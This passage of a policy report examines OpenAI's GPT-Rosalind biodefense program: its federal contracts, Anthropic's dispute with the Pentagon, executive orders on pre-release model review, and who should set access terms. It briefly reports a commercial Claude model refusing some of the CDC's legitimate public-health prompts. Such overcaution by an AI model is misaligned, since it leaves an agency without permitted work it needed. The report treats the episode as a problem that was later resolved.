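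OpenAI promised in its action plan to keep supporting independent evaluations, including by government institutes. For GPT-Rosalind, the most useful next step would be to test refusals in the versions that agencies use, with their own classifier and data-storage settings. The testers could publish the refusal rates while keeping the dangerous questions secret. An agency could also ask OpenAI for those rates before giving its staff the model.

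## How far did the program deepen OpenAI's U.S. government business?

The biodefense program has changed OpenAI's federal business only a little so far. It took the company into a new kind of mission but has brought in no publicly known new federal customers or revenue. It could make OpenAI harder to replace, though mainly where an organisation builds GPT-Rosalind into its own tools. OpenAI gained much more in 2026 from the government's break with OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

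Buntz wrote on 29 May that the step "deepens a government footprint the company has built through the year". He cited a $200 million Defense Department pilot, deployments at three national laboratories and a distribution deal with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. All three are real, but the pilot and the laboratory deployments were almost a year old by then, and $200 million is the pilot's maximum value.

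### OpenAI's federal agreements

| Date | Customer or partner | Kind of arrangement | What OpenAI supplies | Price or value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2025 | Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia national laboratories | Deployments | Models for research and national security | Not public |
| June 2025 | Defense Department | Pilot | Prototypes for administration and cyber defense | Up to $200 million; $1.9 million committed at the start |
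| August 2025 | General Services Administration (GSA), for federal agencies | Purchasing agreement | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency for a year |
| 2025 | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Staff use | ChatGPT | Not public |
| 27 February 2026 | Defense Department | Contract | Models for classified networks | Not public |
| 17 March 2026 | AWS | Distribution deal | Models for sale to agencies | Not public |
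| 29 May 2026 | Selected government and allied partners | Restricted access | GPT-Rosalind | No government price announced |
| August 2026 | Federal users of ChatGPT Enterprise | Upgrade to an existing service | GPT-5.6 models | No separate sum |
| 10 September 2026 | GSA, for federal, state, local and tribal governments | Purchasing agreement | ChatGPT | No licence fee; 50 percent off usage |

**The Defense Department pilot.** OpenAI (2025) announced the pilot when it brought its public-sector work together under the name OpenAI for Government. The company would help the department find uses for AI in cyber defense and in administration, including health care for service members and their families and the analysis of purchasing data. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reported that the department committed $1.9 million at first, less than 1 percent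 of the $200 million ceiling, and expected the work to run through July 2026. The department used an "other transaction" agreement, which lets an agency pay for a prototype outside most of the usual purchasing rules. It is unclear how much the department has spent since, or whether a larger contract followed.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was deploying models at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia national laboratories to speed up research and strengthen national security. The best-documented case is at Los Alamos, where researchers ran OpenAI's o3 reasoning model on Venado, the laboratory's supercomputer. Livermore later used ChatGPT to help develop a preliminary model for fusion research. According to OpenAI, this took hours when it could have taken months.

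In the first General Services Administration (GSA) offer, each agency could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA, 2025). That covered one year of access, with 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models and features, according to OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce*. ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost the government $191 per user a year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

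HHS (2025) described ChatGPT in a privacy assessment as a tool for a variety of language tasks. By March 2026, the department had cleared both ChatGPT and a competitor, Google's Gemini, for daily use, according to the Indian Health Service's *March 2026 DIS Newsletter* (2026).

**Classified networks.** OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out part of its contract with the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The military may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not for domestic surveillance of Americans or to direct autonomous weapons where the law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, and its security-cleared staff help with the work. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

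OpenAI has a deal that lets AWS sell its models to U.S. defense and civilian agencies for classified and unclassified work. The best evidence for the deal is a Reuters report, *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (Sriram, 2026), which said that OpenAI had confirmed it. The deal's value to OpenAI depends on what agencies buy. It has not directly helped GPT-Rosalind, because OpenAI does not offer that model on Amazon's Bedrock platform.

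The two later entries matter more for ordinary office work than for biodefense. The August upgrade gave agencies newer general models within a service they could already use, Nextgov/FCW reported. The September agreement with GSA replaced the $1 offer, which MeriTalk reported was due to expire on 30 September. The new agreement runs for 27 months, until the end of 2028, and includes state, local and tribal governments for the first time.

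### How Anthropic lost federal business

Anthropic had been ahead of OpenAI in classified work. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as OpenAI's. GSA (2025) announced that all three branches of government could get Claude for $1.

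Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down over two restrictions. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage or subvert a national security system.

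OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks the same day. It opposed the supply-chain designation and said it had asked the government to offer all AI companies the same terms and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI still benefited, since agencies that stopped using Claude needed another model. According to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026), the Departments of State, Treasury and Health and Human Services told staff to stop using Claude and, like the military, directed them to rivals such as OpenAI and Google. FedScoop found that NASA, the Office of Personnel Management and the International Trade Administration had stopped using Anthropic's products or planned to.

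Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The rulings so far point in opposite directions:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Paused the President's order while the case continued |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the other law |
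| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. She noted that the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic the day after designating it, when an official wrote that "we are very close here". The government had also dropped its argument that Anthropic could access a deployed model through a back door. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

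The majority on the federal appeals court in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon, upholding its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered.

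On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive branch.

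For now, Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies but is mostly shut out of the military market. GSA restored the company's products to its government AI platform and purchasing schedule after the March injunction, though it is not clear how many civilian agencies have gone back to buying Claude. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic could not enter into new defense contracts, and the September ruling left that designation in place.

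Even so, the government kept some ties with Anthropic. The California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the company's Mythos model in the spring.

OpenAI also had competitors in the military market. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, announced that Google had an agreement with the same Pentagon office as OpenAI, with the same ceiling. In 2026, the U.S. Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* listed eight companies that would supply its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle.

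### Did the biodefense step bring in revenue?

The program has probably deepened OpenAI's U.S. government business very little. OpenAI has not published any revenue from government use of GPT-Rosalind, and approved customers reportedly paid nothing for usage during the research preview. OpenAI has charged for usage since October, but the sums would be small. If ten agencies each ran a hundred analyses a month at $33 apiece, the cost of the earlier example on a FedRAMP endpoint, they would pay a total of $396,000 a year, about a fifth of what the Defense Department initially committed to its pilot.

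The September agreement could bring in far more. OpenAI says that over a million government employees have access to ChatGPT and that about 23 million public-sector workers are now eligible. At the normal fee of $15 a month, a million licences would bring in $180 million a year. OpenAI is waiving that fee and will instead charge for usage at half price. GSA set no minimum order, and OpenAI's government page says each agency places and funds its own. Revenue will therefore depend on how much agencies use the models, and could range from trivial to very large.

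GPT-Rosalind could still help sales indirectly if an agency came to OpenAI for the biology model and then bought more of its general products. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Agencies usually seem to get the general products first, since the most likely users of GPT-Rosalind already have ChatGPT.

### Did it add agencies?

No federal agency is publicly known to have become an OpenAI customer because of GPT-Rosalind. Of the three organisations OpenAI named in May, only Livermore is a government laboratory, and it was already using OpenAI's models.

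OpenAI could complete its plan to onboard public-health agencies without gaining a new customer. The NIH was among its partners by June 2025, and the CDC has used ChatGPT for literature reviews. For such an agency, GPT-Rosalind would be a second OpenAI product.

The break with Anthropic had a much clearer effect on OpenAI's government business than the program did. The State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude to an OpenAI model within about a week of Trump's order.

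### Did it bring new kinds of work?

The program significantly broadened the scope of OpenAI's government work. The company's earlier agreements covered office work, cyber defense, scientific research and military operations. In May, it added outbreak detection, response planning and the development of medical countermeasures, with a specialised model and a separate approval process.

CDC staff had already used ChatGPT to review medical literature, a task that used to take them days or months, and got most first reports in under 30 minutes. OpenAI says 92 percent of the participating experts reported being more productive. This suggests that staff found the tool helpful, though a fast first report is useful only if someone checks it. It also suggests that ordinary ChatGPT can do much of an agency's scientific reading without any special biological approval.

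GPT-Rosalind adds the more sensitive work that a general model may refuse. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude declined some of the CDC's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The episode shows that a public-health agency can need a less restrictive model, which makes a market for GPT-Rosalind plausible. The government later cited the episode repeatedly in its case against Anthropic, but the court found no evidence that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even negligently.

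OpenAI has gone further with its restricted cybersecurity models than with GPT-Rosalind. In September, it offered every verified government body approval to use Daybreak Blue, the version for cyber defenders, at half price and with training. The announcement did not mention GPT-Rosalind. Biology is therefore a new but still small part of OpenAI's government business.

### Is OpenAI harder to replace now?

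After the order against Anthropic, a simple chatbot turned out to be easy to move to another AI supplier. The State Department switched StateChat from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and staff who had built their own assistants on Claude had to move them by 6 March (Defense One, 2026).

Switching suppliers took only a week, but the replacement was worse in one respect. GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than the Claude version's, so users lost access to more recent knowledge, at least temporarily.

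Agencies took longer to remove Anthropic's AI when it was part of a larger project that could not simply continue without it. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI.

GPT-Rosalind could fall into either group. A scientist who uses it to summarise papers could switch to a general model the same day and would mostly notice more refusals. The plugins that connect it to specialist software also work with OpenAI's general models, but that helps only agencies that stay with OpenAI.

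The enzyme platform at the Applied Physics Laboratory would be harder to move to another model. Suppose GPT-Rosalind helps rank thousands of mutant enzymes and the laboratory tests the top 50. Another model would probably produce a different top 50. Before switching, the scientists would need to run both models on enzymes they had already tested and see which one found more of the good ones. If the new model refused some of the questions, they would also have to redesign part of the process.

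The program could therefore tie some organisations more closely to OpenAI, but it is too early to say that it has. In May the laboratory only intended to integrate the model, and no federal agency is publicly known to have built a system around it.

### Do rivals offer governments a similar model?

No other company appears to have announced a comparable biology model for government, one with fewer refusals and a separate approval route for biodefense. But in December 2025, Google DeepMind gave the Energy Department's national laboratories early access to AI co-scientist, a system that generates and compares research hypotheses. Livermore and Los Alamos can therefore try a rival's product for some of the same work.

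Anthropic could probably compete as well. It has already adapted Claude for national security users as Claude Gov, which has fewer restrictions than the commercial version. Claude received FedRAMP High authorisation in June 2025, a level above that of OpenAI's own service. A health agency that needed strong data protection might reasonably prefer an authorised general model to a specialised one that it had to authorise itself.

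OpenAI's lead in this niche may not last. It depends on a fairly small technical advantage and on OpenAI's willingness to refuse approved users less often, and a competitor with a strong general model could match both.

### Should the government want closer ties?

The main argument for close ties is speed. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to congressional leaders on 26 May that AI models improve within months while new computing facilities take much longer. An agency that waits until it needs a model may have nowhere secure to run it. He proposed "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff for government use, and compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Los Alamos could run o3 securely because Venado was already there, but Lehane called this an exception.

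The argument for close ties is strong in biodefense, because an outbreak can spread while a security review is under way. But OpenAI's long-standing relationships across the government have not yet made GPT-Rosalind quick to obtain. Six months after the May announcement, the federally authorised service still lacked the model. A national computing reserve would also help OpenAI, because its models are among those that would run there. The government could reduce that advantage by ensuring that the facilities can run several companies' models.

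Close ties can also make a model more useful. A supplier that understands an agency's work can tell which refusals prevent harm and which only get in the way, and can train staff to notice the model's typical errors. The CDC's experience with Claude supports this, since refusals eased after Anthropic and the government worked on them together. It also suggests that the benefit comes from cooperation, which does not require an agency to rely on OpenAI alone.

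Agencies, for their part, risk becoming dependent on OpenAI. An agency can lose a supplier through a political dispute, as happened with Anthropic, or because the company withdraws. OpenAI can revoke access to GPT-Rosalind, and it has said that it could end its Pentagon contract if the government broke the terms. Losing the model behind an early-warning system during an epidemic could lead to missed cases, a more serious harm than the brief disruption that losing a chatbot might cause.

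An agency can also depend on OpenAI indirectly. Rosalind Biodefense sponsors private developers, and a health department might buy a screening or forecasting tool from one of them without choosing OpenAI. If the developer lost access, the department's tool could stop working. Agencies faced this problem after Trump's order against Anthropic, when staff received a State Department message to cancel everything with the company and also to "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

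Federal buyers have already taken steps to avoid relying on one company. The Pentagon says it wants to prevent "AI vendor lock", HHS has cleared two chatbots, and GSA has invited other AI companies to offer similar deals. These steps work well for general models but help less in specialised biology, where an agency may find only one supplier of a model that answers its questions about viruses.

Critics could also see the low prices as a way to win customers who will later find it hard to leave. ChatGPT's pricing is consistent with that view. An agency paid $1 for a year, more than a million public employees gained access, and from October 2026 agencies had to pay for usage. Rosalind Biodefense similarly gives developers sponsored access while they design their tools. OpenAI has not said what they will pay once the sponsorship ends.

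GSA replies that the cheap offers let agencies try the technology before committing to a long purchase. It credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings, but that figure depends on the price agencies would otherwise have paid, and many might have bought much less at that price. The new agreement has no minimum spend, so an agency can legally stop buying at any time. Leaving may still be expensive if its staff have built hundreds of assistants and procedures around one company's products.

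An agency can limit that cost fairly cheaply by keeping a set of its own past tasks with known answers, running them on a second company's model every few months, and storing its data and instructions in a form both models can use. The same test would show whether the specialised GPT-Rosalind is still worth the extra approval.

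## Who decides the terms on which agencies get such models?

OpenAI decides most of the terms on which agencies get GPT-Rosalind. The company chooses which agencies to admit, what they may use the model for and when to withdraw access. An agency can negotiate or decline, and it makes its own security and purchasing decisions. The federal government became much more involved in the release of AI models during 2026, mainly because officials feared hacking. Apart from the work of one federal testing centre, its new measures hardly address biology.

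### The order that Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026, eight days before OpenAI announced its terms for government access, President Trump called off signing an executive order on reviewing AI models before release. Several companies had planned to send executives to the ceremony. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of" the order, and Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reported that he was worried about losing ground to China.

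The draft executive order described a voluntary framework in which companies would share their most powerful models with the government before releasing them. According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Treasury would have had 90 days to test each model for cybersecurity and national security problems. Officials were reacting largely to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws.

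Some people in the administration wanted mandatory vetting of every new model, while others wanted to require review only from companies seeking government contracts, according to sources cited in The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks among the executive order's opponents in the industry and said that OpenAI had reportedly supported it.

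Buntz's point that OpenAI was setting its own terms rested on this postponement. The timing is right, but the order would probably not have changed those terms, because it dealt with review before release and GPT-Rosalind had been out since April. The order also dealt mainly with cybersecurity.

Trump signed the shelved order on 2 June, four days after OpenAI's announcement, this time without a ceremony. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the signed version cut the government's access period from 90 days in the May draft to 30 and added a consulting role for the Commerce Secretary. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days.

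The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which is now Executive Order 14409, told agencies to build the following process within 60 days:

1. The NSA tests models' hacking abilities with classified benchmarks and sets a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
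3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Developers do not have to take part, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House said in a statement reported by Fortune (2026) that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order still creates a substantial system for reviewing models before release. Once that system exists, a company may find it awkward to refuse to take part.

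The signed order does not mention biology. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 came out the day after the signing, long before the review process was due. The order could cover a later version if it crossed the NSA's threshold, since the model writes code and uses software. The government would then review the model's ability to hack, but the order gives it no process for reviewing the model's biological capabilities.

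### What has the government done since?

| Measure | Does it bind? | Does it cover biology? | Does it reach GPT-Rosalind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June | Agencies only; voluntary for companies | No | Only through hacking ability |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June | A request, which OpenAI accepted | Not a stated reason | No |
| National security memorandum, June | National security agencies, and suppliers through their contracts | Not specifically | Yes, if such an agency depends on it |
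| CAISI testing agreements | Voluntary | Yes | They could |
| "Super Intelligence Force", October | No power over companies announced | Not mentioned | Not directly |

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next general model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the U.S. government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

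OpenAI agreed, and about 20 customers got access at first. The company said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The restriction did not last long, and federal agencies had the models by August.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request, but it had good reason to expect an order if it did. Earlier that month, the administration had barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had taken both offline to comply.

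For a few weeks, the government approved the customers for GPT-5.6 while OpenAI chose the customers for GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI rated both models High in biology, so biological risk cannot explain the difference.

**Testing by CAISI.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. *Tech giants agree to US government AI testing* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that its tests cover biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as hacking, which makes it the federal body best placed to examine GPT-Rosalind. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI has had one since 2024, and *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that CAISI and OpenAI had renegotiated it.

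The May agreements allow testing before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), companies may supply model versions with weaker safeguards or none. If OpenAI's agreement is similar, CAISI could do for GPT-Rosalind what SecureBio did for GPT-6.2 Astra. But a testing agreement does not let CAISI stop a release or decide which agencies get a model.

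The centre may also lack the resources. The Washington think tank CSIS warned in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened the centre's work. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts at a January meeting had already concluded that testing of frontier models lagged behind the models' capabilities.

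Trump signed a separate memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. It could conflict directly with OpenAI's terms. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that their people depend on for their missions. It also bars companies from materially changing such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

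However, OpenAI can revoke access and has already replaced the model twice. An agency under the memorandum would therefore need a contract that limits OpenAI's power to revoke access and lets the agency approve new versions.

The memorandum applies to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that use national security systems or "otherwise serve a national security role". Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, probably falls under it. The CDC probably doesn't for its routine work, though someone could argue that biodefense is a national security role. How much an agency relies on the model also matters. An early-warning system built around GPT-Rosalind would depend on it, while a team that uses it to summarise papers hardly does.

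The rule weakens safety, because OpenAI's monitoring achieves little if the company can't act on what it finds. A contract could address this by letting OpenAI suspend a suspicious account immediately but requiring notice, and perhaps an appeal, before it cuts off the whole agency. OpenAI's unpublished government agreement may already contain such a term.

A company that repeatedly violates the policy could lose its contracts, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the Arms Control Association interpreted the memorandum as an attempt to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic.

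On 29 September, OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under the accord, the companies mostly police themselves.

Five days later, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will coordinate federal AI policy and report to Trump and his chief of staff. The other members named in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them runs a health agency. The task force could still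 take up access to biology models, since its job is to coordinate agencies, but nothing in the announcement suggested that it would.

### Should OpenAI decide?

OpenAI knows GPT-Rosalind best, since it has run the tests and sees how customers use the model. It can also change the safeguards within days. It has a lot to lose, because an attack traced to the model could bring lawsuits, criminal investigations and the end of its biology business. OpenAI has defended its role by choosing the model's users itself and by objecting when the government chose the users of GPT-5.6.

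The White House partly agrees. It argued in June that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute praised the voluntary approach but complained that the order was vague.

A company's veto can also protect the public from its own government. If an official wanted help with work that OpenAI considered too dangerous, OpenAI could refuse. People with little trust in either governments or companies might prefer that both have to agree.

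But OpenAI would suffer only a small part of the harm from a pandemic. Most of it would fall on people who had never used the model, and no lawsuit could compensate them all. OpenAI therefore has less reason to be careful than the public would like. It also benefits from giving a famous agency access, which makes it an imperfect judge of whether that agency's controls are good enough.

OpenAI knows its product best, which is a reason to consult it but not necessarily to let it decide alone. Drug companies know their drugs better than anyone, yet the FDA decides whether they can sell them. The comparison is imperfect because drug regulators have had decades to agree on what a good trial looks like, while no comparable agreement exists on how to test an AI model for biological danger.

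### Should the government decide?

One argument for government control is that an epidemic is a public emergency, and elected governments normally set the rules for risks that people cannot avoid individually. Governments also have classified information that OpenAI may never see about who is trying to make biological weapons.

The most detailed proposal comes from a Harvard team led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who was President Biden's homeland security adviser. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, published in August 2026, recommends binding federal rules for AI models above set thresholds of computing power and biological capability. The developer of such a model would have to:

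- test it for biosecurity risks before release
- watch for misuse afterwards
- report incidents

A federal body, such as CAISI, would write the standards for these tests. Other recommendations are to restrict access to the most sensitive biological data and require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The screening would consider what a sequence does, which is also Fourth Eon's approach.

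GPT-Rosalind would probably be above any sensible biological threshold, since OpenAI itself rates it High. OpenAI already does some version of all three things, but it chooses its own tests, decides what to publish and decides whether to go ahead when the result is borderline. Under the Belfer proposal, OpenAI would have to meet someone else's standard. If that standard included refusals, an agency could finally learn how often the model turns down dangerous requests.

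The proposal would leave other decisions with OpenAI. It doesn't require a company to sell to any particular agency, and the main recommendations don't specify who should approve individual users.

If officials can pick a model's customers without published criteria, they can favour their friends. Critics of government control can point to events in June. Democratic Congresswoman Lori Trahan objected that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, said hardly anyone in his field believed there was a factual basis for the action that led Anthropic to shut down Fable.

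Trahan co-authored a bill to regulate AI, so she was objecting to the lack of rules, not to government involvement itself. A law with public criteria and a right of appeal would address much of her complaint, but it would not solve the government's shortage of biosecurity expertise. A regulator without specialists might approve whatever OpenAI submitted, or block useful work because it could not tell it from dangerous work.

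The government is also a customer, so a health agency that urgently wants GPT-Rosalind for an outbreak has a reason to play down the model's risks. The June memorandum shows the same conflict of interest in national security, where the government wants suppliers to have less power to interrupt its use of their models. Keeping the regulator separate from the agencies that use the model would help, and CAISI is already outside the health department.

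### Could someone independent check?

A third party could at least establish the facts if OpenAI and the government both have a stake in who decides the terms. Another Belfer Center publication proposes licensing private technical auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards on frontier models. The government would define the results it wanted, such as a model reliably refusing to help design a pathogen. Auditors would then check whether each model achieved them, using technical standards from CAISI and its parent institute.

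This arrangement could get around the government's shortage of specialists, because auditors can pay more and hire faster. It could also keep up better with new models, as SecureBio's quick work on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests.

The August report would add rewards for companies that accept independent audits and rigorous testing. They could get tax credits, preference in government purchasing, some protection from lawsuits and priority at federal test sites. Purchasing preference would matter most for GPT-Rosalind, because an agency could favour an audited model without waiting for Congress to require audits. (One contributing author, Shankar Sundaram, has the same name as the Livermore official whom OpenAI quoted in May. If he is the same person, he works with OpenAI's tools, but the report credits him with work on biological data and not on model testing.)

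An auditor that OpenAI picks and pays has a conflict of interest and may hesitate to fail the company. The government could assign auditors instead, or take away the licence of any that missed obvious problems. Each auditor also needs access to a model without safeguards, which creates another place where dangerous knowledge could leak.

An audit can't settle how much risk is acceptable, either. If an auditor found that GPT-Rosalind refused 97 percent of clearly malicious requests, somebody would still have to decide whether that was good enough for a federal laboratory with background checks, or for a county health office without them. The public, through its government, has a better claim to make that decision than an auditor or OpenAI.

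Verification therefore works best alongside the other two approaches. The government could set the minimum standard, auditors could check that the model meets it, and OpenAI could still turn away applicants it did not trust. Most of this would need new law or money. In the meantime, an agency can ask for an outside test as a condition of its own contract.

### What does OpenAI ask of governments?

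In its June action plan, OpenAI asks governments to do quite a lot, but it does not ask them to regulate it. It does not request binding safety standards or an outside say in who gets access.

The requests differ in how much they would benefit OpenAI:

| Request | Benefit to the public | Benefit to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Name priority threats | Officials, not a company, decide what matters most | Small; shows where demand will be |
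| Support manufacturing and surge capacity | More vaccines and drugs in an emergency | Small; makes AI-designed candidates more useful |
| Fund validation (places to test AI tools) | Agencies learn which tools work | Public money could prove its product's value |
| Modernise procurement | Agencies get useful tools sooner | Faster sales |
| Turn pilots into lasting capability | Good tools don't disappear when a trial ends | Long-term revenue |

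The request for manufacturing capacity is the best evidence that the plan is more than a sales document. OpenAI does not make vaccines, and a new factory would help every vaccine developer, including those that never use AI. The request to name priority threats is also easy to defend. If a company had to guess whether a new influenza strain or a toxin deserved more attention, it might choose the one that would bring in more customers.

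Funding for validation is harder to judge. Agencies badly need validation because OpenAI's own tests do not cover outbreaks. A drug company can pay for its own experiments, but nobody earns much from proving that an early-warning system works, so there is a good case for public funding.

But a test site designed around one supplier's product would give that supplier a subsidy and a head start. The government could avoid this by opening the site to every company and publishing both failures and successes. In July, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) listed secure sites for testing general, open-weight and specialised biological models before deployment, which sounds like a shared facility. The Belfer Center would go further and reward safety with priority at federal test sites. OpenAI could then get what it asks for in exchange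 for letting outsiders examine the model.

The government has already begun working towards the faster procurement OpenAI wants, though on different terms. The June memorandum gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to review their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt advanced models "from multiple vendors". OpenAI's plan does not mention competition. Faster purchasing would help its rivals too, but OpenAI would probably gain more than a newcomer because it already has security authorisation and a million government users.

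The public interest and OpenAI's interest are closest when a trial clearly succeeds, since the agency keeps a tool that works and OpenAI gets paid. They differ more when the result is ambiguous. Suppose a health department tries the model for six months and its analysts like it, but it finds no outbreak earlier than the old system did. OpenAI would have every reason to call the trial promising and propose an extension, while the department might do more good by spending the money on two more epidemiologists.

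OpenAI's plan offers a reasonable way to handle such cases. It calls for measurements that separate "promising demonstrations from validated progress" and says the company's work should be judged by results such as earlier warning and more effective countermeasures. Before a trial, an agency could write into the agreement what result would justify continuing and require that someone other than OpenAI do the scoring.

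The government could also depend less on any company's terms by building some of the capability itself. The Belfer report proposes a National Institute for Bioresilience, a government-industry partnership that would develop advanced biological AI with its own computers and data. It also proposes a reserve of biotechnology capacity, including computing power, modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines agree in advance to provide aircraft in an emergency. A similar agreement for AI models, made before an outbreak while the agency still has time to bargain, would settle price, access and the conditions for cutting the agency off.
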